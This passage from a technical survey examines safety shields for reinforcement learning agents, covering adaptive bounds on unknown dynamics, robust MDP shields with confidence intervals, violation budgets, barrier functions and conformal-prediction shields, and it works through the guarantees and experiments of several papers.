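The two methods also differ in speed. On a grid of 400 cells, preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would mean solving $2^{400}$ problems. Corsi and colleagues solve one problem per cell in advance, and updating a shield this way is up to five times faster than computing one from scratch. An update takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, but the simulated robot chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. Their robots also sometimes got stuck. The method of Feng and colleagues only has to evaluate a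 few formulas, and in their experiments shielding added less than 3 milliseconds per step.

### A slope that changes along the track

In a second version of the train example, the unknown is a function instead of a single number. The track's unknown slope adds $f(x)$ to the train's acceleration at position $x$. The designer assumes that $f$ never exceeds $F$, which is smaller than the braking strength $B$, and that $f$ changes by at most $k$ per metre.

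A measurement at position $x_i$ now gives only a local bound. At another position $x$,

$$f(x)\le\omega_i+k|x-x_i|+\eta_i .$$

The bound loosens as the train moves away from $x_i$, so the shield stores a value $y$ that starts as the latest bound on $f(x)$ and grows at the rate $kv$. With $k=0.0025$, for instance, a bound of 0.2 m/s² grows to 0.45 m/s² after 100 metres. The shield replaces $y$ whenever a new measurement gives a tighter bound.

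The train will brake on track that it has not measured yet, so the shield computes the stopping distance in two steps. It first assumes the steepest possible slope for the whole way, which gives a distance of

$$D=\frac{v^2}{2(B-F)}.$$

Since the train will stop within $D$ metres, the slope term can reach at most $y+kD$ on the way. The shield then recalculates the stopping distance with this smaller bound. With $B=4$, $F=3$ and a speed of 30 m/s, the first step gives $D=450$ metres. If $y$ is 0.2, the slope term is at most $0.2+1.125=1.325$ m/s², and the stopping distance falls to 168 metres.

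Averaging in old readings reduces the noise, but each one comes with the extra term $k|x-x_i|$. The best number of readings to average depends on how quickly the slope changes and how noisy the sensor is.

### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues compared an agent with an adaptive shield, an agent with a fixed shield that kept the initial bounds, and an agent with no shield in each of four simulated systems. All agents received the inferred bounds as input to their policies, so the two shielded agents differed only in whether new bounds changed the shield. Each result is an average over three training runs, and a higher return means better performance.

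| Case study | Return, adaptive | Return, fixed | Return, no shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 7.0 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 9.1 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.1 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 4.2 | −5.0 | 3.9 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.6 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 987 |

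Neither shielded agent crashed during or after training. The unshielded agents still crashed after training in every setting except the train with the precise sensor.

In the hill study, a train starts 1,000 metres from a station at 30 m/s and has to stop in the last 100 metres before it. The fixed shield lowered the return compared with no shield, and the adaptive shield recovered a little over half of that loss. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed limit $F$ was very conservative, which leaves more room for improvement.

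This study has uniform measurement noise of up to ±0.3 m/s², for which there is no exact formula for the bound on an average. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the errors, gives a margin of

$$0.6\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

for $n$ equally weighted readings. The shield averaged 20 readings at a time. If 20 steps pass between updates, the first one may use an $\varepsilon$ of $2.5\times10^{-7}$, and the margin is 0.37 m/s². Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives 77 m/s², far above the 3 m/s² that the designer assumed anyway. With Chebyshev's inequality, the adaptive agent's return was 5.4, no better than with the fixed shield.

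The varied-track study tested the trade-off in averaging, with a different track in every episode. In the first setting, the slope could change quickly and the sensor was precise. A policy that used readings at every step earned 9.6, while one that waited 20 steps earned 8.5, because a train at 30 m/s covers 600 metres in that time and a bound can loosen by 1.2 m/s². In the second setting, the slope changed slowly and the sensor was very noisy. The policy that waited earned 8.7, and the one that used readings at every step earned only 6.4. Even using the whole budget on a single reading gives a margin of 5.2 m/s² in this setting, twice the assumed limit. The learned inference policy earned 9.1 in both settings, slightly less than the best fixed schedule in the first and slightly more in the second.

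In the river study, the unknown is in the safety specification rather than the equations of motion. A robot has to find a bridge at night using a lamp that consumes energy and works only at close range. The robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it had measured the bridge's position. With the fixed shield, it could never be certain enough to cross, and its return of −5.0 equals the penalty for 50 steps with the lamp off.

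In the aircraft study, another aircraft either follows the rules of a collision avoidance system or might do anything. Two independent sources report whether it follows the rules, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly reporting that it does. Meeting a budget of one in ten million takes both reports, because the chance that both are wrong is one in a hundred million. If both confirm that the aircraft follows the rules, the agent can make a gentler avoidance manoeuvre. However, each source misses 10% of the aircraft that do follow the rules, so the agent treats 19% of them as unpredictable.

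The size of the budget mattered most in this last study. Raising it from one in a billion to one in ten per episode increased the return from 6.0 to 10.1, still without crashes. On the varied tracks with the noisy sensor, the same change raised the return from 8.6 to 10.2 but led to about 124 crashes per training run. Each of those runs has at least 4,000 episodes, so the theorem would have permitted 400 or more crashes.

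The absence of crashes at small budgets is weak evidence about the exact risk. Three runs of 4,000 episodes without a crash are compatible with a true rate as high as one in 4,000, whereas the guarantee is for one in ten million, so confidence in the guarantee has to come from the proof. The shields required proofs of 32 statements, of which 27 needed little or no human help. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in less than an hour.

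### What the designer still has to get right

The theorem applies only to what Feng and colleagues call compatible environments. In these, the true motion follows the assumed equations for some value of the unknowns, the sensor errors have the stated distribution, and the initial bounds are correct. For the sloping track, $k$ must also limit how quickly the true slope changes.

A wrong noise distribution can be especially misleading, because averaging removes random errors but not a constant offset. In the coasting example, a sensor that always reads 0.3 m/s² too low would give an upper bound on $\varphi$ of about 0.01, although the true value is 0.1. More readings would tighten the bound without correcting it. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) instead uses conformal prediction, which sets the error margin from the size of earlier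 prediction errors.

The unknown numbers must also stay constant, because the shield only ever tightens its bounds. Suppose observations have raised the stop-sign car's lower bound on $\theta$ to 0.863, but then its brakes overheat and $\theta$ drops to 0.7. The shield still lets the car accelerate when it is 18 metres from the sign, and the car crosses the line at about 3 m/s. The same happens if the form of the equation is wrong, for example if the brakes are weaker at high speed but all the readings come from low speeds.

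The designer can prevent some of these failures by resetting the bounds to their initial values at the start of each episode, as the varied-track study does. If a parameter drifts no faster than a known rate, the designer can also loosen its bounds over time, as the bound on the slope loosens with distance. The aircraft shield does this for the other aircraft's speed, using that aircraft's maximum acceleration as the rate.

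New readings might also reveal the problem. After the brakes overheat, another 25 pairs of readings would put $\theta$ below about 0.74, but the stored lower bound is 0.863. No constant $\theta$ satisfies both bounds, so a model monitor could raise an alarm. The published algorithm does not compare the bounds and would keep using the old lower one.

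## Estimating unknown transition probabilities and allowing for the error

The train had a single equation of motion, so every reading helped narrow the range of the same few unknown numbers. If the designer instead describes the environment as a list of states, each action in each state has its own transition probabilities. Often the only way to learn them is to take the action in that state many times and count the outcomes.

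### The trouble with observed frequencies

On the icy road, a car that slides onto the verge has at least a 20% risk of ending up in the ditch. A shield with a 5% limit should therefore allow driving fast in the lane only if the probability $p$ of a slide is at most 0.25.

If $p$ is really 0.3, there is a 22% chance that an estimate from 50 drives will be low enough for the shield to allow the action. With ten independent actions like this one, the chance that the shield wrongly allows at least one is 92%. The agent may well settle on that action, since risky actions often bring higher rewards.

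In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) used several simulated environments to test shields computed from observed frequencies. With small and moderate samples, these shields frequently failed to keep agents safe with the required probability, although the agents often earned high rewards.

### An adversary who picks the probabilities

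An interval MDP replaces the probability of each possible transition in an ordinary MDP with a lower and an upper bound. The lower bounds are above zero, so a possible transition never disappears from the model. A robust MDP is more general because it allows any set of probability distributions over the next states for each state and action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat a robust MDP as a game. The agent picks an action, and an adversary then picks a distribution from the set. Let $\beta(s)$ be the lowest risk of harm that the agent can guarantee from state $s$, whatever the adversary does. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and in every other state

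$$\beta(s)=\min_a\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of distributions for action $a$ in state $s$. The right-hand side is the worst-case Bellman operator. A computer starts with $\beta=0$ in all safe states and applies the operator until the values settle.

Suppose every uncertain probability on the icy road could be 0.1 higher or lower than assumed. In the worst case, a slow car on the verge slides into the ditch with probability 0.3 and a fast one with probability 0.6, so $\beta$ is 0.3 on the verge. In the lane, $\beta$ is 0 because a slow car never slides there. Going fast in the lane has a worst-case risk of $0.3\times0.3=9\%$, compared with 4% using the estimates and 1% in the best case. The two probabilities multiplied here are each 50% higher than their estimates, but the worst-case risk is more than double the estimated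 risk. A longer chain of uncertain steps would increase this ratio further.

The probabilities the adversary chooses must still sum to 1. If a fast car can also slide straight into the ditch, the intervals might be 0.7 to 0.9 for staying in the lane, 0.1 to 0.3 for the verge and 0.01 to 0.1 for the ditch. The adversary gives the ditch 0.1 and the lane its minimum of 0.7, which leaves only 0.2 for the verge.

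Usually the adversary may choose the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. This keeps the computation fast, whereas the general problem with linked choices is NP-hard. It also adds caution, because the adversary can combine probabilities that could not occur together. For example, if worn tyres make the car slide in every state, its sliding probabilities should rise and fall together, but the adversary can choose probabilities that fit good tyres in one state and worn tyres in another.

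### From counts to intervals

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple interval. If the agent has taken an action $n$ times, the true probability of an outcome lies within

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its observed frequency with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta=0.001$, the half-width $\eta$ is about 0.195 after 100 observations and 0.0195 after 10,000. Narrowing the interval by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as much data. If the observed frequency of slides is 0.2, a cautious designer needs about 1,520 fast drives to bring the upper bound down to 0.25, even if the risk on the verge is already certain.

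A guarantee about the whole model requires all the intervals to be correct at once. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore divides the permitted error probability by the number of transitions. This widens the intervals only slightly. With 1,000 transitions and a total error probability of 0.1, each interval gets $\delta=0.0001$, and its half-width after 100 observations rises from 0.195 to 0.223. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) prints this step with the half-width itself divided by the number of transitions, which would make the intervals narrower and void the guarantee.

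Both papers also centre the interval on an estimate that mixes the counts with a prior, while Hoeffding's inequality applies to the raw frequency. With two possible outcomes and a prior weight of 10 for each, 18 drives without a slide give an estimate of 25% instead of 0. The interval's half-width for $\delta=0.001$ is then 0.46, so the prior shifts the centre by more than half of the half-width. This shift shrinks as the counts grow, but strictly, the stated guarantee needs an interval centred on the raw frequency.

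Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events, which matter a great deal for safety. If 1,000 drives produce no slide, it gives an upper bound of 6.2% on the probability of a slide. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is based on the exact binomial distribution and gives a bound of 0.76% for the same data.

### Narrower intervals without a guarantee

Suilen and colleagues also propose linearly updated intervals. The designer starts with a prior interval from $l$ to $u$ and a strength $m$, which counts like a number of earlier observations. If $k$ of $n$ new observations show the outcome, a simplified version of the update, given in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), produces the interval

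$$\left[\frac{m\,l+k}{m+n},\ \frac{m\,u+k}{m+n}\right].$$

The table below shows the half-widths for a prior interval from 0 to 1 and a strength of 10. The last column is the standard error of the observed frequency when the true probability is 0.2.

| Observations | Hoeffding, $\delta=0.001$ | Linear update | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 0.0195 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |

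The width of the linearly updated interval shrinks roughly as $1/n$, but the sampling error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. After 10,000 observations, this interval contains the true value of 0.2 only about 10% of the time. The interval still approaches the true value as the counts grow, so its error becomes small in absolute terms. But if a shield treats the upper bound as the worst case, the true probability will often exceed it. Brorholt and colleagues, who use both kinds of interval, also state that only the Hoeffding version gives a guarantee from finite data.

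The advantage of linear updates is that they can follow a changing environment. The full method gives each interval two strengths and uses the lower one when new data contradict the interval. Suppose the interval for the probability of a slide is 0.18 to 0.22, with strengths of 50 and 100. The road then freezes harder, and half of the next 100 fast drives end in a slide. The method uses the strength of 50, so the interval becomes 0.39 to 0.41. With a strength of 100, it would have risen only to 0.34 to 0.36.

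The train's shield could only tighten its bounds, so it could not adjust when a parameter changed. Linearly updated intervals can move and even widen again, but in this example the new interval still does not contain the new slide rate of 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality does not solve this either, because it assumes that all the observations come from one fixed distribution.

### Blocking or allowing an uncertain action

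Brorholt and colleagues give an example where the interval does not show whether an action is within the risk limit. The action leads to harm with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes the best case, 10%, and allows it. If the true risk is 15%, the robust shield is needlessly strict, and if it is 25%, the optimistic shield is unsafe.

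With enough data, the two shields eventually agree. If the risk comes from a single transition, a half-width of 10 percentage points requires 380 observations at $\delta=0.001$. If the observed frequency is 15%, the robust shield allows the action only once the half-width falls to 5 points, which requires about 1,520 observations. But the agent can't collect these observations while the robust shield blocks the action. This is the main reason to consider an optimistic shield, even though it offers no protection against an action whose risk the agent has not yet measured.

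### A limit for each action and a limit for the whole run

The icy-road driver never took a forbidden action but still far exceeded the risk limit, because the shield checked each action separately. Heck and colleagues give a three-step example with a 20% limit on the probability of harm. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk of harm. The last step has a 10% risk of harm whatever the agent does.

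If the agent takes the first risk and then acts as safely as possible, its total risk is $0.1+0.9\times0.1=19\%$, so a shield that counts only future risk allows the action. At the second step the same calculation gives 19%, so the shield allows the second risk too. An agent that takes both risks has a total risk of $1-0.9^3=27.1\%$.

In one experiment by Heck and colleagues, an agent manages a device's power and tries to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. Without a shield, a greedy agent reached a bad state with probability 47.9%. A simple shield that limits how much risk an action may add did not change this probability, whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%. Their shields built from recorded histories reduced it to 1%, 5% and 9.7% respectively.

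Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve the problem with a violation budget, the probability of harm that the agent may still incur. It differs from the safety budget of Feng and colleagues, which limits the probability that any inferred bound is wrong. At the start, the violation budget equals the limit for the whole run. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state. If the current budget is $y$, the shield requires

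$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\le y\qquad\text{and}\qquad v(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{for every }s'.$$

So the expected budget cannot grow, even in the worst case, and each next state receives at least the budget the agent needs there. If the policy chooses at random among actions, the left side is the average over those actions.

The remaining budget summarizes in one number the history that the simple shield ignores. In the three-step example, the initial budget is 0.2, and harm counts as a budget of 1. If the agent takes the first risk, then $0.1+0.9v\le0.2$, so at most 0.111 is left for the second step. The second risk needs 0.19, so the shield now lets the agent take it with a probability of at most 12%, which uses up the limit exactly. If the agent chooses the harmless action first, the whole 0.2 is left and it can take the second risk freely.

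Uncertainty about the model makes the budget tighter. Suppose each 10% risk is known only to be between 8% and 12%. The worst-case total risk of taking the first risk and then playing safe is $0.12+0.88\times0.12=22.6\%$. The agent may take the first risk with probability at most 76% and must then play safe. If the true risks are 10%, its total risk is 16.8%, so about 3 percentage points of the limit go unused.

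### What "sound" and "optimal" mean here

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys their shield stays within the limit for the whole run, whichever probabilities the adversary picks from the sets. The sets contain the true probabilities with the chosen confidence. When they do, the real environment is one of the adversary's options, so the limit holds there too.

They also prove that the shield is optimal, meaning that for every policy that is safe against all adversaries, some policy that obeys the shield earns at least as much reward. This result requires the exact values of $\beta$. With approximate values, the loss of reward has an upper bound.

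This is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, whose shield had no information about what the policy would have done in the state that was not reached. With a violation budget, the shield has that information, because the agent must assign a budget to each possible next state before the next state is sampled. Under the 50% limit in their example, the agent can give one of the two states a budget of 1, which permits the harmful action there, and the other a budget of 0, but it cannot give both a budget of 1.

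The implementation loses part of this advantage because it raises every next state's budget above its minimum by the same margin, instead of letting the agent divide the budget freely. In the two-state example, each state would receive 0.5, so the agent could never take the harmful action with probability 1 in either one. The policies remain safe, but the best safe policy may not be among them.

The "optimal" policy is also optimal only relative to the learned model. A policy that is safe in the real environment is still forbidden if it is unsafe under the worst probabilities in the sets. The paper bounds the reward lost this way, but without discounting, the bound includes a waiting time whose only general estimate grows exponentially with the number of states. The bound is therefore little help in judging how much data is enough for problems of realistic size, and the experiments are more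 informative.

### All the data come first

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of three tasks: streaming media, crossing a grid with bombs, and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action, set the confidence in the whole model to 95%, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The full Pacman game has up to $2^{28}$ arrangements of coins for each position of the player and the ghost. The coins do not affect safety, so the shield used a model without them, with only 4,624 states.

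The required probability of staying safe was 95% in ordinary Pacman and 50% in a slippery version. The robust shields met these requirements wherever the computer could construct them. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no policy was safe enough in the worst case, so there was no shield to test. With more data, rewards rose towards those of a shield that used the true probabilities. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes. An agent that hit the ghost in 10% of episodes, twice the limit in ordinary Pacman, would still complete 15 in a row without a collision 21% of the time. The plots average many such evaluations, but the proof is still a better reason to trust that the shields keep risk within the limit.

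All of these samples came from a simulator before the agent began to learn. The streaming task has 1,040 states and two actions, so it would need 41.6 million samples at 20,000 per combination. Nothing restricted the actions during this phase, and the method needs samples of even the most dangerous ones. This does no harm in a simulator, but the guarantee then covers the real environment only if the simulator has the same transition probabilities. To collect the samples on a real icy road, the designer would have to send a car fast along the verge repeatedly. The paper's claim of safety during learning covers the policy's training but not the collection of the data used to build the shield.

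### When the dataset is fixed

Galesloot and colleagues consider an agent that cannot collect new data and learns only from records of an earlier policy, the baseline. A standard method for this setting, called safe policy improvement, improves on the baseline where the dataset has enough examples and copies it elsewhere. "Safe" here means only that the new policy is unlikely to get much less reward than the baseline, so the new policy is still dangerous wherever it copies dangerous behavior.

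The shield computes worst-case risks from an interval MDP and removes every action whose risk exceeds the limit, from both the new policy and the baseline. At the chosen confidence level, each action that passes this test also meets the limit in the real environment. The theorem assumes that every state has such an action. If a state has none, the program allows the least risky actions, as other probabilistic shields do. The test ignores risk from earlier actions, so the guarantee applies to each action and not to the whole run.

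Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded versions of two algorithms on four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs each. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pacman game with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs earned more than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, small datasets led to a policy that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

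These results measure reward, not how often harm occurred. Harm always gave a negative reward, so a negative total shows that a policy is unsafe, but a policy with a positive total may still have caused some accidents.

In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline did worse as the dataset grew. With little data, the wide intervals made the shield stricter than the designer's limit required. As the intervals narrowed and the limit stayed the same, the shield allowed more actions, including some bad ones. A designer who tunes the limit on a small dataset may therefore choose one that is too loose for a larger one.

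### Transitions that nobody has observed

Most of these methods assume that the designer knows which transitions can occur (the transition graph) and lacks only their probabilities. If the graph omits a possible transition, such as a slow car sliding out of its lane, the probability intervals will not account for it, however many transitions are counted.

Data alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore also test a version that assumes a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If the lower bounds of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 minus this minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%. If a slow car stays in its lane on all 757 drives, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for $\delta=0.001$ exceeds 99%, and the designer can rule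 out a slide. But the assumption would be false if the car slid once in a thousand drives.

An earlier method, presented in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022), works without a given graph. It learns an automaton, a finite machine of states and transitions, while the agent trains. The algorithm first arranges all recorded sequences of actions and observations in a tree, with a separate state for every history, and then merges states whose recorded continuations look alike. It solves a safety game on the resulting automaton to obtain a shield, and repeats the process regularly as new records arrive.

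Merging states lets the shield generalise. In a water tank like the one described earlier, two different sequences of valve settings may lead to the same level. If opening the valve after one sequence caused an overflow, the shield can block that action after the other, even though the agent has never tried it there. But a wrong merge can make the shield block harmless actions. The standard algorithm merges two states unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training, this often made safe actions look unsafe. Waga and colleagues therefore merge states only when a long enough stretch of matching data supports it.

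The shield also lets the agent take any action it has not seen before, because otherwise the agent could not explore. In experiments, the shield significantly reduced the number of undesired events during training, but it could not guarantee safety because it blocks only actions that resemble earlier failures. A car with such a shield would have to run a stop sign at least once before the shield could block it from doing so.

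*Automata Learning Meets Shielding*, published by Tappler and colleagues the same year, also uses automata learning to shield an agent exploring an unknown MDP. Suilen and colleagues note that earlier work by Tappler and colleagues on learning such models gives only point estimates of the transition probabilities and makes strong assumptions about the model's structure.

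## Constraints built on learned models of continuous motion and images

Counting transitions only works if the agent returns to the same state many times, and a moving car is almost never at exactly the same position and speed twice. The problem is worse for a robot with a camera, because even a small 256 by 256 pixel colour image contains almost 200,000 numbers. A learned model of such a system has to predict what will happen in a new state from what happened in similar ones, and the shield has to allow for prediction errors.

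### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

A control barrier function $h$ gives every state a number that is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, use it to limit how fast an agent approaches the edge of the set. Their shield allows an action if

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

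where the designer picks $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The agent can therefore use up at most a fraction $\eta$ of its remaining margin in one step. The function $h$ only qualifies as a control barrier function if every state in the safe set offers such an action.

Suppose a robot at position $x$ moves along a corridor towards a wall at 10 metres, and its action $a$ is the distance it covers in one step. With $h(x)=10-x$ and $\eta=0.2$, the condition becomes $a\le0.2(10-x)$. The robot may move up to 1 metre at the 5-metre mark, but only 0.2 metres at the 9-metre mark. If the policy outputs 1.5 metres at the 5-metre mark, the shield adds a correction of −0.5 metres, the smallest change that satisfies the condition. This is the projection method described earlier.

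Cheng and colleagues use only linear barrier functions so that a computer can quickly find the smallest correction at every step. A linear function suits the corridor but not the stop-sign car, whose safe set has a curved edge. If the car can brake at 5 m/s² and travels at up to 20 m/s, a single linear function has to keep it at least four seconds' travel from the sign. At 20 m/s that is 80 metres, although the car can stop in 40. Several linear functions together would fit the curve better.

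The designer also has to supply a valid safe set, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge is hard to compute. Distance to the sign alone would not define one, because it can still be positive when the car can no longer stop. If no action satisfies the condition, their shield picks the action that violates it least. With $\eta=0.2$, repeatedly violating it by 0.1 metres could carry the robot up to half a metre past the wall's position.

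### Estimating the unknown part of the motion

To allow for a wrong model, Cheng and colleagues write the motion as

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t)+g(s_t)\,a_t+d(s_t),$$

where $f$ and $g$ come from the assumed model and $d$ is the unknown remainder. After each step, the agent subtracts the model's prediction from the observed state, which gives one noisy measurement of $d$. A Gaussian process turns these measurements into an estimate $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for every state, including states the agent has never visited. It does this with a kernel, a formula for how closely the values of $d$ in two states should agree.

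In the corridor, let $d(x)$ be an unknown push from a sloping floor. The shield then allows

$$a\le0.2(10-x)-\mu(x)-k\,\sigma(x),$$

with $k=2$ for 95% confidence. Suppose the designer expects pushes of around 0.3 metres per step in either direction that vary over distances of about a metre. The robot then measures a push of 0.1 metres at the 5-metre mark, with a measurement error of about 0.05. The limits on $a$ are:

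| Position | No push | Unknown push, no data | After one reading at 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 6 m | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 8 m | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

A negative limit means the robot has to back away. Without data it cannot go beyond 7 metres, but each reading along the way extends its range a little. A reading helps only near where it was taken, whereas for the train with two unknown numbers, any reading tightened the shield along the whole track.

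The bound depends on the kernel. A reading on dry floor at 5 metres narrows the Gaussian process's bound at 5.5 metres, even if a patch of ice starts in between. The confidence level also applies to only one state at a time. With $k=2$, the push exceeds its upper bound in about 2.3% of states, so the chance of at least one error over 20 unrelated states is 37%. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless give the single-state probability as the probability of staying in the safe set throughout. Guaranteeing that probability for the whole run would need a wider bound.

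In their first experiment, the agent had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, and the assumed model overstated both its mass and its length by 40%. Two standard learning algorithms left the safe region by a wide margin during training, while the same algorithms with the barrier function never left it. The theorem does not guarantee this result. The two errors make the model underestimate the effect of a given torque by a factor of 2.7. This error grows with the action, as it would with weak brakes, so $d(s)$, which depends only on the state, cannot represent it.

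In a second experiment, a car in a line of five had to keep 2 metres from its neighbours. The model ignored drag and noise in every car's acceleration. The shielded agents had no violations, while almost all unshielded trials had collisions, even late in training.

A Gaussian process also slows down as data accumulate, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of data points. Cheng and colleagues kept only about the latest 1,000 points.

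### Fitting a few coefficients during each episode

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, by Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, deals with robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity change from episode to episode without any sensor reporting them. It predicts the next state with a function encoder,

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

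The functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained beforehand on 1,000 recorded episodes with many different parameter values. They stay fixed during an episode, and a least-squares fit to the transitions observed so far gives the coefficients $b_i$. Three functions were enough in the main experiments.

For a car whose acceleration is $\theta u+\varphi$, as in the train example, two functions are enough, the command $u$ and the constant 1. If a command of 2 produces 1.9 m/s² and a command of −6 produces −5.3 m/s², the fitted coefficients are $\theta=0.9$ and $\varphi=0.1$. A function encoder learns the functions as well as the coefficients, so nobody has to write down the equation, but that also leaves no equation to prove anything about.

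At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard that no action could cause harm in one step, let the policy act.
2. Otherwise, sample several candidate actions from the policy.
3. Predict the next state for each candidate.
4. Score each candidate by its predicted distance from danger, minus a margin for prediction error.
5. Choose at random among the best candidates with a positive score. If there are none, take the candidate with the highest score.

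Conformal prediction sets the margin in step 4. It ranks the prediction errors observed so far and uses one of the largest as a bound $\Gamma$ on the next error. With $t$ past errors and a permitted miss rate $\delta$, the bound is the $\lceil(t+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$-th smallest error. For 100 errors and $\delta=2\%$, that is the 99th smallest. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it exceeds $\Gamma$ with probability at most 2/101, whatever the distribution of the errors.

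The margin is $2\Gamma$ because the robot and the hazard could each be $\Gamma$ away from their predicted positions. Suppose the robot must stay 0.2 metres from an obstacle and the predicted distance is 0.27 metres. With $\Gamma=0.02$ the score is 0.03, so the action passes. With $\Gamma=0.05$ it is −0.03, so the action fails.

This shield checks only one or two steps ahead because prediction errors accumulate. Like a probabilistic shield with too short a horizon, it can therefore miss later dangers.

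### When the agent's behaviour changes the errors

The ranking argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. A learning agent easily breaks this assumption. If a robot drives slowly for 100 steps, its prediction errors might all be below 0.02. If the policy then speeds up and errors of 0.05 become typical, nearly every new error exceeds the bound, although the calculated chance was 2%. The shield can contribute to the speedup, because small errors shrink the margin, which permits faster driving.

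Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption generally fails here. They use data from the current episode only, and an adaptive version of the method. After each step it changes the working miss rate $\alpha_t$ by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target, $\lambda$ is a step size and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the bound failed and 0 otherwise. A failure lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next bound. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, cite the standard guarantee for this rule. Over $T$ steps, the share of failures differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda)/(T\lambda)$, with no assumption about the data at all.

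However, this guarantee covers only the average. With $\alpha=0.02$ and $\lambda=0.05$, it allows up to 38 failures in 900 steps, all of which could occur while the robot approaches an obstacle. The method also spends the first 100 steps of each episode collecting errors without applying the margin, when the robot has the least data about its new parameters.

The safety theorem is about an average too. If every unsafe step costs 1, the long-run average cost is at most

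$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the long-run share of steps at which no action passes the test. With $\delta=2\%$ and $\bar\epsilon=5\%$, up to 6.9% of steps may be unsafe. Even with $\bar\epsilon=0$, an average of 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000 would satisfy the theorem. The proof also assumes that the error bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ at each step, which the adaptive rule does not ensure.

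### Results on eight tasks

Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in a circle. The table compares RCPO, an algorithm that penalises unsafe steps, with a shielded version that samples ten candidate actions and adds a training term to steer the policy away from unsafe actions. Plain RCPO received the true hidden parameters, while the shielded agent had to infer them.

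| Task | Return, RCPO | Return, shielded | Unsafe steps, RCPO | Unsafe steps, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 16.4 | 16.4 | 2.50% | 2.29% |
| Point robot, button | 9.0 | 8.2 | 1.69% | 1.98% |
| Point robot, push | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.63% | 0.65% |
| Point robot, circle | 30.8 | 30.0 | 2.47% | 2.16% |
| Car, goal | 15.6 | 13.7 | 2.23% | 1.84% |
| Car, button | 5.7 | 5.5 | 1.89% | 1.92% |
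| Car, push | −0.09 | 0.23 | 0.60% | 0.86% |
| Car, circle | 11.8 | 11.6 | 1.58% | 1.44% |

The shielded agent was safer in only four of the eight tasks here, although the paper's text reports consistently lower cost rates. Across all four sample sizes in the paper, from 5 to 50 candidates, it was safer in 19 of 32 comparisons. With three training runs each, many of these differences could be due to chance. Plain RCPO was already below 2% in five of the tasks, so a 2% limit is not a demanding test of a shield.

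The evidence for the method is stronger on unfamiliar parameters. During training, each parameter was between 0.3 and 1.7 times its normal value. For testing, Kwon and colleagues used factors of 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 and added obstacles to most tasks. In their plots, the full method combines high return with few unsafe steps in every task, while the other algorithms are less consistent or have much lower return. On unfamiliar parameters, the function encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as networks that received the true parameter values.

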